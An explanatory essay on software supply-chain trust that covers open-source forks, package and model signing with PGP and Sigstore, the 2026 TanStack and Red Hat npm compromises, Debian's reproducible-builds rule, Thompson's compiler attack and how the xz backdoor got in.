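Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for fast access. Until 2024 its licence let anyone use, change and sell the code. That March, the company that owns Redis moved later versions to licences that restrict selling it as a cloud service. Within days, several experienced Redis contributors started Valkey, a fork of the last version under the old licence. The non-profit Linux Foundation hosted it, and its backers included Amazon, Google and Oracle.

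Some Linux distributions do not accept software under Redis's new licences. Fedora replaced Redis with Valkey in version 41, and Arch Linux chose Valkey in 2025. In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL, a recognised open-source licence, as an option from version 8. Distributions could then accept Redis again, but Valkey already had its own developers and was established in several of them.

Redis had a security team and active developers when its users left, so this case offers little evidence about whether neglected repairs drive users away. Users moved because they no longer trusted the owner to keep the license terms the same, and the fork, Valkey, gave them nearly identical software from people who already knew the code.

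### What made trust pass to a fork

All three forks started with people who had worked on the parent, including Libav, which failed, so knowing the code at the time of the split was not enough. In the two older cases, the distributions chose the project that kept more people working on it year after year. That was the fork, LibreOffice, in one case and the parent, FFmpeg, in the other.

Winners and losers both had a public, readable history, so it can't explain why one side won, but it did let outsiders judge them. Anyone could see when FFmpeg had fixed an error and check whether Libav still contained it, and Jurczyk could run the same damaged files through both. Debian's members therefore didn't have to rely only on each project's opinion of itself.

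The ability to take fixes from the other side mattered more. FFmpeg merged most of Libav's changes every day, so its users got the work of both teams. Libav rarely took anything from FFmpeg, though it was legally free to. Mühlenhoff attributed the Libav developers' failure to run the available test files themselves to a lack of people and "a general animosity", which may also have kept them from taking FFmpeg's patches. Libav's habit of reworking inherited code probably also made those patches harder to apply.

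Licences can make code sharing one-sided even when developers cooperate. LibreOffice can include code from Apache OpenOffice, but Apache's rules do not let OpenOffice copy LibreOffice's code into its own source unless the author also licenses it to Apache. Redis can use Valkey's code, but Valkey can't copy Redis's newer code without changing its own licence. When someone finds a flaw in old code that both databases share, Valkey's developers may have to write their own fix. A fork in that position needs enough skilled developers to manage without its parent's patches.

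A fork that takes patches from its parent also continues to depend on the people who wrote them. In 2026 a group of European companies forked the office suite OnlyOffice to create Euro-Office, which they promoted as a way for Europe to rely less on foreign software. TechRadar's *LibreOffice slams rival Euro-Office as a 'de facto ally' of Microsoft lock-in* reports that the news site Cybernews traced up to 99% of the code to developers in Russian time zones, and that Euro-Office still merges selected changes from OnlyOffice. A time zone is not evidence of malicious code, and The Document Foundation, which has criticised Euro-Office, makes a competing product. But if people choose a fork because they distrust the parent's developers, the fork's maintainers have to review every change they take from the parent.

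Independent governance is a better explanation for why forks began than for why users stayed. LibreOffice's founders wanted freedom from Oracle, and Valkey's backers did not want one company to control the licence. But OpenOffice also belongs to an independent foundation, Apache, whose members elect its board every year. Apache's procedures put OpenOffice's unfixed, overdue flaws on public record but did not provide programmers to fix them. FFmpeg won Debian back while one person was doing most of its work.

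When a distribution adopted a fork, the fork gained many users at once, but most had not chosen it and their preferences did not necessarily change. In a survey of about 300 people by Gentoo, a distribution that offered both media libraries, 189 wanted FFmpeg as the default and 15 wanted the fork, Libav. Debian contributor Dmitry Smirnov suspected that Debian had become "life support for libav". If he was right, Debian's support had kept the fork going without fixing its shortage of developers.

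Linux distributions preferred LibreOffice from the start, but most Windows users have no distribution to compare projects for them. They look for a program they have heard of, and for many that was OpenOffice. In April 2014 Apache claimed 100 million OpenOffice downloads, four times as many as LibreOffice had claimed by 2013.

The OpenOffice name was still attracting users a decade later. In October 2021 the Apache Software Foundation reported up to 2.4 million downloads a month. Project reports collected in Apache's *OpenOffice* (2025) put the total at 380.6 million on 1 September 2024 and 389.8 million on 1 July 2025, or about 920,000 a month. Interest had probably fallen, although the two monthly figures may not count the same things. OpenOffice released no new version between those two dates, so few of the 9.2 million downloads can have been updates prompted by a release. The latest version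 available during those ten months dated from December 2023, and Apache's security team was listing flaws that had been open for more than a year.

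## What does a signature on a package or a model file prove?

Debian's archive signature is useful because Debian decides whose uploads to accept and puts its own key on every user's machine. An open registry does neither, so even when authors sign their packages, users have to work out whose key it is and whether that person should be publishing the package. PyPI, the Python registry, accepted authors' signatures for years but stopped in May 2023.

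### Author signatures on PyPI

Authors made these signatures with PGP, a system for encrypting and signing files. Anyone can create a key labelled with somebody else's name and email address, as Brockmeier (2024) explains in *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*. Debian's members deal with this by signing each other's keys, but someone who downloads a Python package usually has no such connection to its author.

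Stufft's *Removing PGP from PyPI* reports a 19 May 2023 audit of package signatures. Over three years, package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major keyservers, the public directories of keys. Nearly half of the rest were unusable for other reasons, such as having expired or having no valid link to an identity. Only 36% of the keys let a user confirm both that a signature was valid and whose it was.

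Better keys would not have helped much, because the 50,000 signatures covered only about 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. An installer that refused unsigned files would have refused nearly everything. An attacker who replaced a package therefore did not need to forge a signature, since a missing one looked normal. PyPI still accepts uploads that include signatures but silently ignores the signatures.

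Some Python developers objected to the removal in a forum thread, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*. One argued that PyPI was partly to blame for the low use of signatures, because its administrators had talked for years about dropping the feature. The cloud-computing project OpenStack had responded by publishing its signatures on a separate site. Another participant had counted signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016, so use had fallen since then. The decline is consistent with the first developer's argument, but it would also have happened if most of PyPI's newer authors had never thought of signing anything.

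Another objector said that the overall numbers were irrelevant because a user who has carefully checked a few authors' keys needs only those authors' signatures, which PyPI had removed before offering a replacement. This is a fair point, although authors can still publish signatures elsewhere, as OpenStack does for the distributions that package its software. A third developer valued PGP because it let users check a publisher without trusting anybody in between, which PyPI's eventual replacement does not allow.

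### Signing without a permanent key

The replacement is Sigstore, which Red Hat started and the Linux Foundation took over in 2021. PyPI, npm and GitHub have all adopted it. Developers do not have to look after a key, because each signature gets a new one. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer's software creates a new pair of keys.
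2. The developer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues an identity token, a short signed statement that this person controls the account.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account. The certificate typically expires after 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the file's hash with the secret key.
5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Sigstore's public log, which returns a proof that the entry is there.
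6. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof alongside the file, and no longer needs the secret key.

The proof in step 5 is small even for a large log. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash stands for the whole log. To show that an entry is included, it supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a million entries. A user can repeat the hashing with those 20 hashes and check that the result matches the published hash for the whole log. If the operator altered an old entry, the final hash would change.

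Users no longer have to search keyservers or worry about expired keys. They check that the signature and the proof are valid and that the certificate names the right account, which they still need to know in advance.

The log can't stop someone who takes over a developer's account from signing malware, but it makes the signature public, so a developer who checks the log can notice it. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this with Certificate Transparency, a similar log for website certificates that also depends on people checking it. Certificate Transparency followed a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates.

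Sigstore's critics dislike its dependence on a few large companies. In 2024, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation proposed that Python itself stop publishing PGP signatures and rely on Sigstore alone. Brockmeier reports that none of the major Linux distributions had a process for checking Sigstore signatures at the time. Fedora's Python maintainer wanted to verify them offline, and a Debian developer thought it hard to justify changing Debian's tools for a single project.

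According to Sigstore's threat model, which a reader quoted in a comment on Brockmeier's article, a valid signature guarantees under normal operation that the signer logged in with the named account at the stated time. It does not guarantee that the signer should have had access to the account, or that the software is any good. The reader added that if a project signs with the same GitHub account that it uses to update its code, Sigstore adds nothing except another point of failure. That is a little too harsh, since Sigstore still keeps a public log, but a thief who steals that account can both change the code and sign it.

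### Publishing from a build service

Authors used to upload packages to npm with a token that lasted for months or years. Anyone who stole it could publish from anywhere until somebody cancelled it. Trusted publishing replaces that token with an arrangement between the registry and a build service, often GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for projects on GitHub. The project tells the registry which repository and job may publish its package. When the job runs, the build service gives it an identity token, which the registry exchanges for short-lived permission to publish.

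The build service can also produce a provenance attestation, signed by Sigstore, which records which service and job built the package and from which repository. The SLSA standard places npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2. At that level a hosted service runs the build and the attestation is authentic. Build Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that nobody can use one build to tamper with files another will reuse, influence a later build or reach the signing key. According to SLSA, users at Level 2 have to trust each developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the build service.

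| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Author's PGP signature | The holder of a certain key signed this file | Origin, if the user knows whose key it is |
| Sigstore signature | Someone logged in to a certain account signed this file at a certain time | Origin, if the user knows which account to expect |
| Trusted publishing | The registry received this file under the identity of a job that the project had registered | Origin |
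| Provenance attestation | The build service reports building this file from a certain repository | Origin, and correspondence if the build was not compromised |

None of them addresses soundness. A provenance attestation is only the build service's report, even on whether the package corresponds to its source code, because the user has not compared the two.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript libraries, including React Router, which receives more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages, and all 84 had valid provenance.

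TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how this happened. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran the proposed code before anyone approved it. That code left altered files in a store that the project's release job also used. About eight hours later, two routine updates started the release job, which loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then took the job's identity token and used it to publish to npm. The attacker did not steal any npm tokens or change the release job's instructions.

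The project's tests failed during both runs, so the release job skipped its own publishing step. The packages appeared on npm anyway, because the attacker's code had uploaded them directly.

The malware could steal cloud passwords, access keys and publishing tokens from anyone who installed one of the packages. It then used stolen credentials to infect other packages the victim maintained. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, but investigators there found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

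TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a full description at about 19:50. It could not remove most of the packages itself, because npm does not let authors remove a package that other packages depend on. People could keep installing the malware while TanStack waited for npm's staff to act. TanStack admits that it was lucky, because an attacker whose code didn't break the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

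### What SLSA had promised

The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, main branch and release job as the source of the malicious packages, but that job was also running someone else's code.

Unit 42 and the security company StepSecurity described the packages as having Build Level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's strongest guarantee for builds had failed. SLSA replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation, and that a service meeting Level 3 would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports the reply. The attacker tampered with files that another build reused and reached the identity token from inside a build, and Level 3 rules out both.

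SLSA also admits that its levels do not cover whether a project has configured its automated jobs safely. TanStack made this kind of mistake when it let a job run a stranger's code with too much access. A user who required packages to come from TanStack's usual build service would have accepted the malicious ones. SLSA concedes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted job, no rule about the resulting attestation can undo the damage.

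Both release runs ended in failure, yet npm had received new packages from them. A monitor with a simple check for whether a run succeeded could have raised an alarm within minutes, but SLSA's standard tools for users do not check this.

TanStack drew a different lesson, which was that nobody reviews each release under trusted publishing, and once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the build job can obtain permission to publish. Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token that thieves used to look for, but it makes the build job a more valuable target. TanStack suggested either having a person approve each release again, with short-lived tokens, or finding a way to detect packages that come from an unexpected step in the job.

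### Red Hat, June 2026

Three weeks later an attacker published malicious packages under Red Hat's name by a different route. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in a code editor extension gave the attacker control of a GitHub account on 29 May. The attacker used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's repositories. Unit 42 reports that these changes bypassed code review and that the attacker then started the build jobs, which published the packages with valid provenance on 1 June.

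Red Hat identified 32 compromised packages from the web interface of one of its services. Hackread's *Miasma Malware Hits 32 Red Hat Packages via Compromised GitHub Account* reports 96 malicious versions of these packages. Red Hat found that none of its products contained a compromised version, and closed the incident on 17 June.

A Level 3 build service would probably not have helped, because it would have built the malicious code faithfully and attested to it. SLSA's separate Source Track addresses this problem with requirements for recording whether a change passed review before it entered the source code. Someone who required that record could have rejected the Red Hat packages, provided Red Hat had been producing such records and the attacker could not fake a review.

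A crude inspection of the packages' contents would have been more useful than checking their attestations. In the sample Unit 42 examined, the attacker had replaced a file of about 200 kB with an unreadable one of 4.29 MB.

Attackers have since done the same to other projects. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another npm tool, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another compromised package.

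These cases do not show how often provenance misleads people, because nobody has counted the attacks it prevents. Provenance should work well against impostor packages, whose publishers cannot produce an attestation that names the real project's repository. It may also help when an attacker has stolen a maintainer's npm account but does not control the project's build. On 19 May, according to Unit 42, an attacker used one stolen account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. If those projects normally published from a build service, users who required provenance from that service could have rejected versions published through the account alone.

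### Signing a model

Model publishers can use the same tools, because any file can be signed. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with PGP keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signed uploads for fewer than 2% of its models, which resembles PyPI's experience. They propose Sigstore instead, and have released an open-source library that uses it to sign models.

A large model usually consists of many files. The library goes through them in alphabetical order and combines their hashes into one hash for the whole model. It splits large files into 1 GB pieces so that a computer can hash several at once, then joins the pieces' hashes end to end and hashes the result. For pieces C₁ to Cₙ and hash function H, the file's hash is H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), where ‖ means joining end to end. The publisher signs the model's hash through Sigstore and uploads the signature with the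 weights.

Signing a model takes a modest amount of computing time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama 3.1 8B, a 30 GB repository, in about 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-weight version, at 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. A user has to hash the model again to verify it, but checking the signature itself adds only about 6 milliseconds and needs no internet connection.

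A signed model assures the user that neither Hugging Face nor somebody who broke into it has swapped the weights. The risk is real, since researchers in 2023 found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a thief upload models under someone else's name. The protection depends on keeping the signing identity separate from the upload account. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could vouch for publishers' identities, which would make signing almost effortless. But then a thief who took over a publisher's Hugging Face account could probably sign as well as upload, and the publisher would have to notice the thief's entry in the public log.

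Meiklejohn and colleagues say plainly that a signature on its own reveals nothing about how a model was made or what it does.

### Why the signature stops at the first change

Suppose a company releases a model and signs the file's hash. If a hobbyist fine-tunes or quantizes the model, the new file has a different hash, so the company's signature is not valid for it.

The user cannot tell from the failed check whether the hobbyist improved the model's medical knowledge or planted a backdoor. The check fails the same way for a careful conversion, a malicious one and a damaged download. People who run derivatives therefore have to ignore the failure, and then the parent's signature no longer protects them.

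The hobbyist can sign M′ along with a statement that it came from the model with hash H(M), but the signature proves only that the hobbyist made that statement. H(M) is public, so anyone can copy it into a statement about any file.

A dishonest converter could exploit this by secretly altering M to get a model T, quantizing T and signing a statement that names H(M) as the parent. A user who checks the statement will find that the converter's signature is valid, that the downloaded file matches the hash in the statement and that H(M) is the hash of the company's model. But none of these checks connects the quantized file to M. To find the lie, the user would have to quantize M in the same way and compare the two files.

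Debian avoids the same problem with curl by publishing Stenberg's signed archive and its own changes separately. An adapter allows something similar, since the company's signature on the parent model's files remains valid and the adapter's maker can sign the adapter. But each signature covers only its publisher's own files, and neither publisher has vouched for how the model behaves with the adapter applied.

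If a hosted build service quantized M and signed an attestation naming H(M), the converter could not lie about the parent model without compromising the service or the job. Users would then depend on that service as npm's users depend on GitHub Actions, and this arrangement would have the weakness that the TanStack attack exposed. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that attackers have already targeted services that convert models to safer file formats.

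Cryptographers are also working on proofs that a model came from a declared training procedure. Some of these proofs require the trainer to hand over all the training data. Others, called zero-knowledge proofs, let the trainer keep the data private, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that scales to large models with a practical proof size and running time. Distillation is harder for signatures to handle, because the student model may contain none of the teacher's weights. The teacher's signature can remain valid on the teacher's own files, but users have no file they can compare to find the connection between the two models.

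## What do reproducible builds prove, and what can they miss?

A provenance attestation is only the build service's own report of how it built a package, and the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. Reproducible builds let outsiders check that report by repeating the build. If they get the same file, nobody tampered with the original build, unless the same tampering happened on both machines.

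*What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) uses the SolarWinds attack as its example. A second build on a machine the attackers had not touched would have exposed the code they inserted. Anyone can make a second build of open-source software, but outsiders could not do so here because SolarWinds did not publish its source code.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

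Compiling a program is far more predictable than training a model, but a build also picks up details from the machine it runs on. Holger Levsen, a Debian member who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, lists the common causes of differences between builds in the slides for his talk *reproduce.debian.net* (2026). Timestamps fill the first two lines of the list, followed by build paths (the names of the folders where the build ran) and "all the rest".

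| What the build picks up | How it changes the finished file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The program contains the moment of its compilation, or an archive stores the time at which the build wrote each file | Give every tool the same fixed date |
| Folder names | Debugging information contains a full path such as /home/anna/curl | Build in the same folder, or replace the path with a fixed one |
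| File order | The disk returns a list of files in no particular order, and the archiving tool packs them in that order | Sort the list before packing |
| Language and time zone | One language setting sorts "Zebra" before "apple" and another after it, and dates change with the time zone | Use the same settings for every build |
| Order inside a tool's memory | Perl, a programming language, can write out the same table of data in a different order on each run | Sort the data before writing it |

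Some of these repairs are tiny. According to LWN, developers can fix the file-order problem by sorting the file names before passing them to tar, the archiving tool. Many tools now take the date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, if it is set, instead of from the computer's clock. Debian normally sets it to the date of the latest changelog entry, which is the same for everyone. A tool called strip-nondeterminism removes leftover timestamps from a package after the build.

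Other causes take more work to fix. Some programs use the current time as a shortcut for creating a unique name, and their authors have to rewrite that code. To find such problems, developers use disorderfs, a file system designed to behave inconsistently, for instance by shuffling the order in which it lists files. By May 2026, Levsen had counted 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs in Debian.

Developers do not try to remove every difference between builds, since a newer compiler may produce different instructions because it has improved. A rebuilder therefore needs to know which compiler Debian used, and Debian's build machines record this in a .buildinfo file. The file lists the exact version of every package installed during the build and the hashes of the finished packages. Cannon points out that this record is useful even if nobody achieves an identical rebuild, because people can search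 it for a tool that later turns out to be compromised.

### Rebuilding one package

Volunteers run a program called rebuilderd, which repeats Debian's builds and publishes the results. For each package, the check goes roughly as follows:

1. A Debian build machine compiles the package and writes the .buildinfo file.
2. An independent machine downloads the finished package, its source code and the .buildinfo file.
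3. It fetches the listed versions of the compiler and other tools from Debian's store of old packages, and assembles a small Debian system from them.
4. It compiles the source code inside that system.
5. It compares the new package with the one Debian shipped. The package passes only if every bit is the same.

A failed comparison reveals little by itself. A Debian package is an archive that contains other archives, so one different date in a manual page changes the hash of the whole package. The developers wrote diffoscope to unpack both copies layer by layer, turn binary formats into readable text and show where they differ. A person can then see whether the difference is a date or a function that does not appear in the source code.

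Diffoscope's report can still leave it unclear why two builds differ. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team gives an example in a follow-up to the team's May 2026 announcement. Each compiled program carries an identifier, calculated during the build, that depends partly on the debugging information. Debian moves that information into a separate package, which the automatic comparison does not currently include, so the report may show that the identifiers differ but not why.

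Harmless differences between builds matter because they can hide an attack. If a thousand packages already fail the check because of dates and folder names, one more failure caused by tampering is unlikely to stand out. Levsen's list of common causes ends with a half-joking remark that there might be backdoors among the rest.

Users also have to trust whoever did the rebuilding. Levsen runs one of the rebuilders and asks his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" He counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, and would like them to publish their results in transparency logs so that anyone can compare them. A Debian user can already run a program, debian-repro-status, that looks up the results for every installed package. On the system in Levsen's slides, nobody had reproduced 60 of the 2,268 packages.

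### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian began rebuilding its whole archive automatically in late 2014, when it had about 25,000 source packages. By January 2015 more than 80% of them were reproducible, according to *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* (Edge, 2015). From 2017 Debian's policy said that packages should build reproducibly, but maintainers could ignore this without consequences.

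The release team changed that on 9 May 2026 and announced it the next day in *bits from the release team*. The script that moves packages from unstable to testing now blocks any new package that rebuilderd cannot reproduce. It also blocks an update if the version already in testing was reproducible and the new one is not.

The rule has several exceptions. Packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible can stay, at least for now. A maintainer who cannot fix a package may ask the release team for an exception but must explain why. The team also exempts some packages that only Debian's installer uses, and it can ignore results from particular processor types. In a mailing-list message of 11 May, Levsen wrote that it would be "a few more years" before every package in a Debian release was reproducible on all eight processor types Debian supports.

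News reports and Debian's own pages give different percentages of reproducible packages because the project runs two kinds of test. The tests that now determine whether a package may enter Debian's testing distribution try to recreate the package Debian ships, using the recorded tools. An older set of tests builds each package twice under different conditions, such as the date and language setting, and compares the results.

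| Debian edition (ordinary 64-bit PCs), May 2026 | Rebuilds that match the shipped package | Packages that build identically under varied conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (the future Debian 14) | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Unstable | 97.6% | 91.1% |
| Stable (Debian 13) | 95.6% | |
| Security updates for stable | 82.7% | |

The percentages in the two columns do not measure quite the same thing, because the varied-condition tests also count packages that could not be built at all (3.4% of unstable) and introduce changes that an ordinary rebuild would not involve. In June the figure for testing rose slightly to 95.4%, with 1,256 packages giving two different results.

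LWN's brief on the announcement, *Debian to require reproducible builds*, reports Gioele Barabucci's caution that Debian's rule covers only builds inside Debian's own build environment. A package can pass and still come out differently on another system. Gevers accepted that some people call this the easy test, but replied that it checks what users care about, which is whether somebody can reproduce the programs they actually run. He is right about security, because tests that vary the build conditions never examine the file Debian shipped and would give the same result if an intruder had taken over Debian's build machines. Those tests are useful for finding the causes of differences before they appear in a real rebuild.

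The low figure for security updates is a weakness, because people install those packages quickly and on internet-facing machines. However, it comes from a small group in which only 15 source packages had failed, and Debian's maintainers may be able to fix most of them.

### Rebuilding outside Debian

Debian can rebuild so much partly because its own machines build packages in the same way and record the tools they used. People who publish on PyPI build their packages in their own ways, and according to Cannon, Python lacks a defined method for reproducing those builds. *No Snake Oil*, a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised, used two automatic rebuilding systems on 12,180 popular Python releases. Only 15.4% of one system's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched the published file byte for byte.

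The researchers also wrote a tool that applies rules for ignoring harmless differences. When both builds started from equivalent source code, the tool accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds as equivalent. This makes the check far more useful for PyPI, but unlike with an exact comparison, an attacker could hide something in whatever the rules mistakenly ignore.

A build can also stop being repeatable over time. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, compiles apps itself and checks whether the builds are reproducible when it publishes them. In another study that Reproducible Builds summarised, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. They succeeded with 83% of them, and 94% of those builds were identical to the originals. Most of the failures happened because software that the app needed was no longer available. Checking an old file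 therefore depends on somebody having kept the software needed to rebuild it.

### Thompson's compiler

Two people who rebuild a package usually use the same compiler. If that compiler is malicious, both will get the same malicious file and their hashes will match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how well such a compiler could hide in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language that it compiles, so they need the existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this:

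1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler processes the program that checks users' passwords, it inserts a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler processes the source code of a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code and installs the resulting binary as the normal compiler.
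4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But if they recompile the compiler, the installed binary detects this and inserts both rules into the new binary. An ordinary reproducible build can't reveal the attack either, because every rebuild of the compiler starts with an infected compiler.

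David A. Wheeler's answer, which he presented in 2005 and developed in his 2009 doctoral thesis, is called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one. Suppose that A is the suspect binary, S is its source code, and T is the unrelated compiler:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's because T generates different instructions, but B should behave as S says.
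2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A.

If compiler A matches its source code S, it was made by compiling S with a compiler that behaved as S specifies. B, which a second compiler T produced from S, also behaves that way, so compiling S with B should produce a file C identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, T would not normally have added them to B, so C will lack them and differ from A. The test works even if T has backdoors, as long as none of them would affect S in the same way. Wheeler carried out the test on several compilers, including the widely used GNU C compiler.

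The method works only if compilation is reproducible, because otherwise A and C could differ even without tampering. A match also shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S to check what it does.

Another answer is to avoid starting with a large binary. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how distributions such as NixOS and Guix try to build everything from a very small first program. That program can do little more than produce a simple assembler, which turns basic instructions into machine code. The simple assembler builds a better one, and many steps later the process produces a modern C compiler. Guix's developers have reduced the first program to 357 bytes. A person can check 357 bytes by hand, and every later step starts from readable source code. The builder still has to trust the processor and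 operating system that run the build.

Nobody knows how often attackers have tried Thompson's method. In 2015, XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, added malicious code to about 4,000 apps in the App Store. A speaker whose talk LWN reported described it as the first such attack anyone had seen. But XcodeGhost did only the easier half of what Thompson described. It did not hide itself in later versions of the compiler, so developers could get rid of it by installing Apple's own copy.

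### How the xz backdoor got in

The most serious known attack on Linux distributions in recent years relied on a maintainer's reputation rather than a malicious compiler. Most of the practices described so far would not have caught it.

xz is a compression program. Many other programs use its library, liblzma, and distributions use xz to unpack source archives. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending patches, and they were useful. Other accounts then complained to Collin that he was neglecting the project and should accept help. According to Malka, the same attacker was behind these accounts. Collin gave Jia Tan permission to change the code and publish releases, and Jia Tan continued to do legitimate work.

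In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, both with a backdoor in two parts. The harmful machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. xz's developers keep damaged and strange files there to check that the program handles them correctly. The instructions for extracting the code were only in the release archive that Jia Tan packed and signed. They were in a file called build-to-host.m4, which looks like one of the many that a common set of build tools generates.

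The attack worked in these steps:

1. A distribution downloaded the signed archive and started to build xz.
2. The altered file found the disguised test files and extracted a script and a piece of compiled code from them.
3. The script checked whether the build was for one of the distributions it targeted. If so, it put the compiled code into liblzma.
4. On the user's machine, the program that accepts remote logins, sshd, loaded liblzma when it started.
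5. The hidden code replaced the function that checks a certain type of login key. Anybody with the attacker's own key could then run commands on the machine.

Step 4 depended on a downstream change. The original sshd does not use liblzma, but Debian and Fedora had patched it to report its status to another part of the system through a library that loaded liblzma. The patch was harmless by itself, but it gave the attacker a way from a compression library into remote logins. Neither the sshd developers nor the xz developers would have found that connection by testing their own program.

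The usual checks did not help. The signature on the archive was valid and correctly identified Jia Tan as its maker. Debian's requirements for its members did not apply to Jia Tan, who maintained xz but was not a Debian member. Collin knew Jia Tan only as a name attached to good work. Debian's packagers accepted the new version into unstable, and about a week later it moved to testing.

An independent rebuild would also have passed because Debian's source package contained Jia Tan's archive, with the altered file inside. Anyone who compiled that source code in the recorded environment would have produced the same backdoored library, with matching hashes. Reproducible builds check whether the binary corresponds to the source code, and in this case it did.

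Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident when he noticed that remote logins on machines running Debian unstable were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to liblzma and then to the altered build file. The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen thinks the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years without that delay.

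### Could a better check have caught it?

Debian's developers began arguing about this on the debian-devel mailing list on 29 March 2024, the day the news became public. Antonio Russo wrote that he usually compares a release archive with the project's repository before packaging it, and had assumed that Debian had tools to do this for everyone. He thought Debian might have avoided the problem if it had such tools.

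Guillem Jover, who works on Debian's basic packaging tool, doubted that comparing the xz release archive with the repository would have exposed the attack. The harmful code was already in the repository, and release archives contain many generated files that the repository lacks, so a comparison would always produce a long list of differences. Russo suggested deleting everything that Debian could generate itself and comparing the rest. The altered file would then either have disappeared or stood out. Jover replied that Debian's tools would not have regenerated this file, because xz did not use the package the file supposedly came from. Russo thought this was exactly why the comparison would have exposed it, but he admitted that if he had seen the altered line himself, "there's a good chance my eyes would have glazed over".

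Another developer, Vincent Bernat, argued that if Debian had built directly from the repository, the attacker would have put everything there. A participant who signed as Ted thought building from the repository might still have helped. The attacker had put nearly all of the backdoor in the repository but made it active only in the release archive, presumably to keep it away from people who build and test the repository's code. If the attacker had been forced to activate it in the repository, somebody might have noticed earlier, though Ted was not sure, because xz had so few developers.

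Kekäläinen later went through Debian's xz package step by step in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, on his blog, Optimized by Otto. He concluded that a careful packager who followed best practices would not have spotted the backdoor. For a later, clean version of xz, the differences between the repository and the archive include a generated script of 26,434 lines. The only visible oddity in the altered file was a version number of 30 where other copies had 3 or 5. The commit that added the test files had no explanation, and no test used them, but this kind of carelessness is common in many projects.

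Malka is more optimistic and proposes a check that doesn't require anybody to read the differences. The check builds the program twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the copy of the repository that GitHub packs automatically, and compares the finished libraries. The many harmless extra files in the archive do not matter if they leave the library unchanged. If the libraries differ, something in the archive has affected the result.

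Malka tried this on NixOS, the distribution he contributes to. The two libraries were identical with a normal version of xz, and identical again with the backdoored version 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted distributions such as Debian and Fedora, and its script did nothing on NixOS because the conditions were wrong. The libraries differed only after he set a variable by hand to make the script continue. The one from Jia Tan's archive was then 258 kB, compared with 210 kB for the clean one, and contained an extra function called _get_cpuid.

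Malka acknowledges in a footnote that his method would not actually have caught the backdoor on NixOS. It would probably have caught it on Debian or Fedora, where the backdoor was active, if either distribution had been running the comparison and its xz builds were reproducible. Malka's argument is compatible with Kekäläinen's, because Kekäläinen asked what a person could notice by reading, while Malka described a check that a machine could run on every release.

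Bernat's objection also applies to Malka's method. An attacker who knows about the comparison can put the whole backdoor in the repository, and the two builds will then match. But the attacker would have to leave the activating instructions where other developers and automated tests could find them. This creates a real risk of discovery, but only in projects where enough people look at the code.

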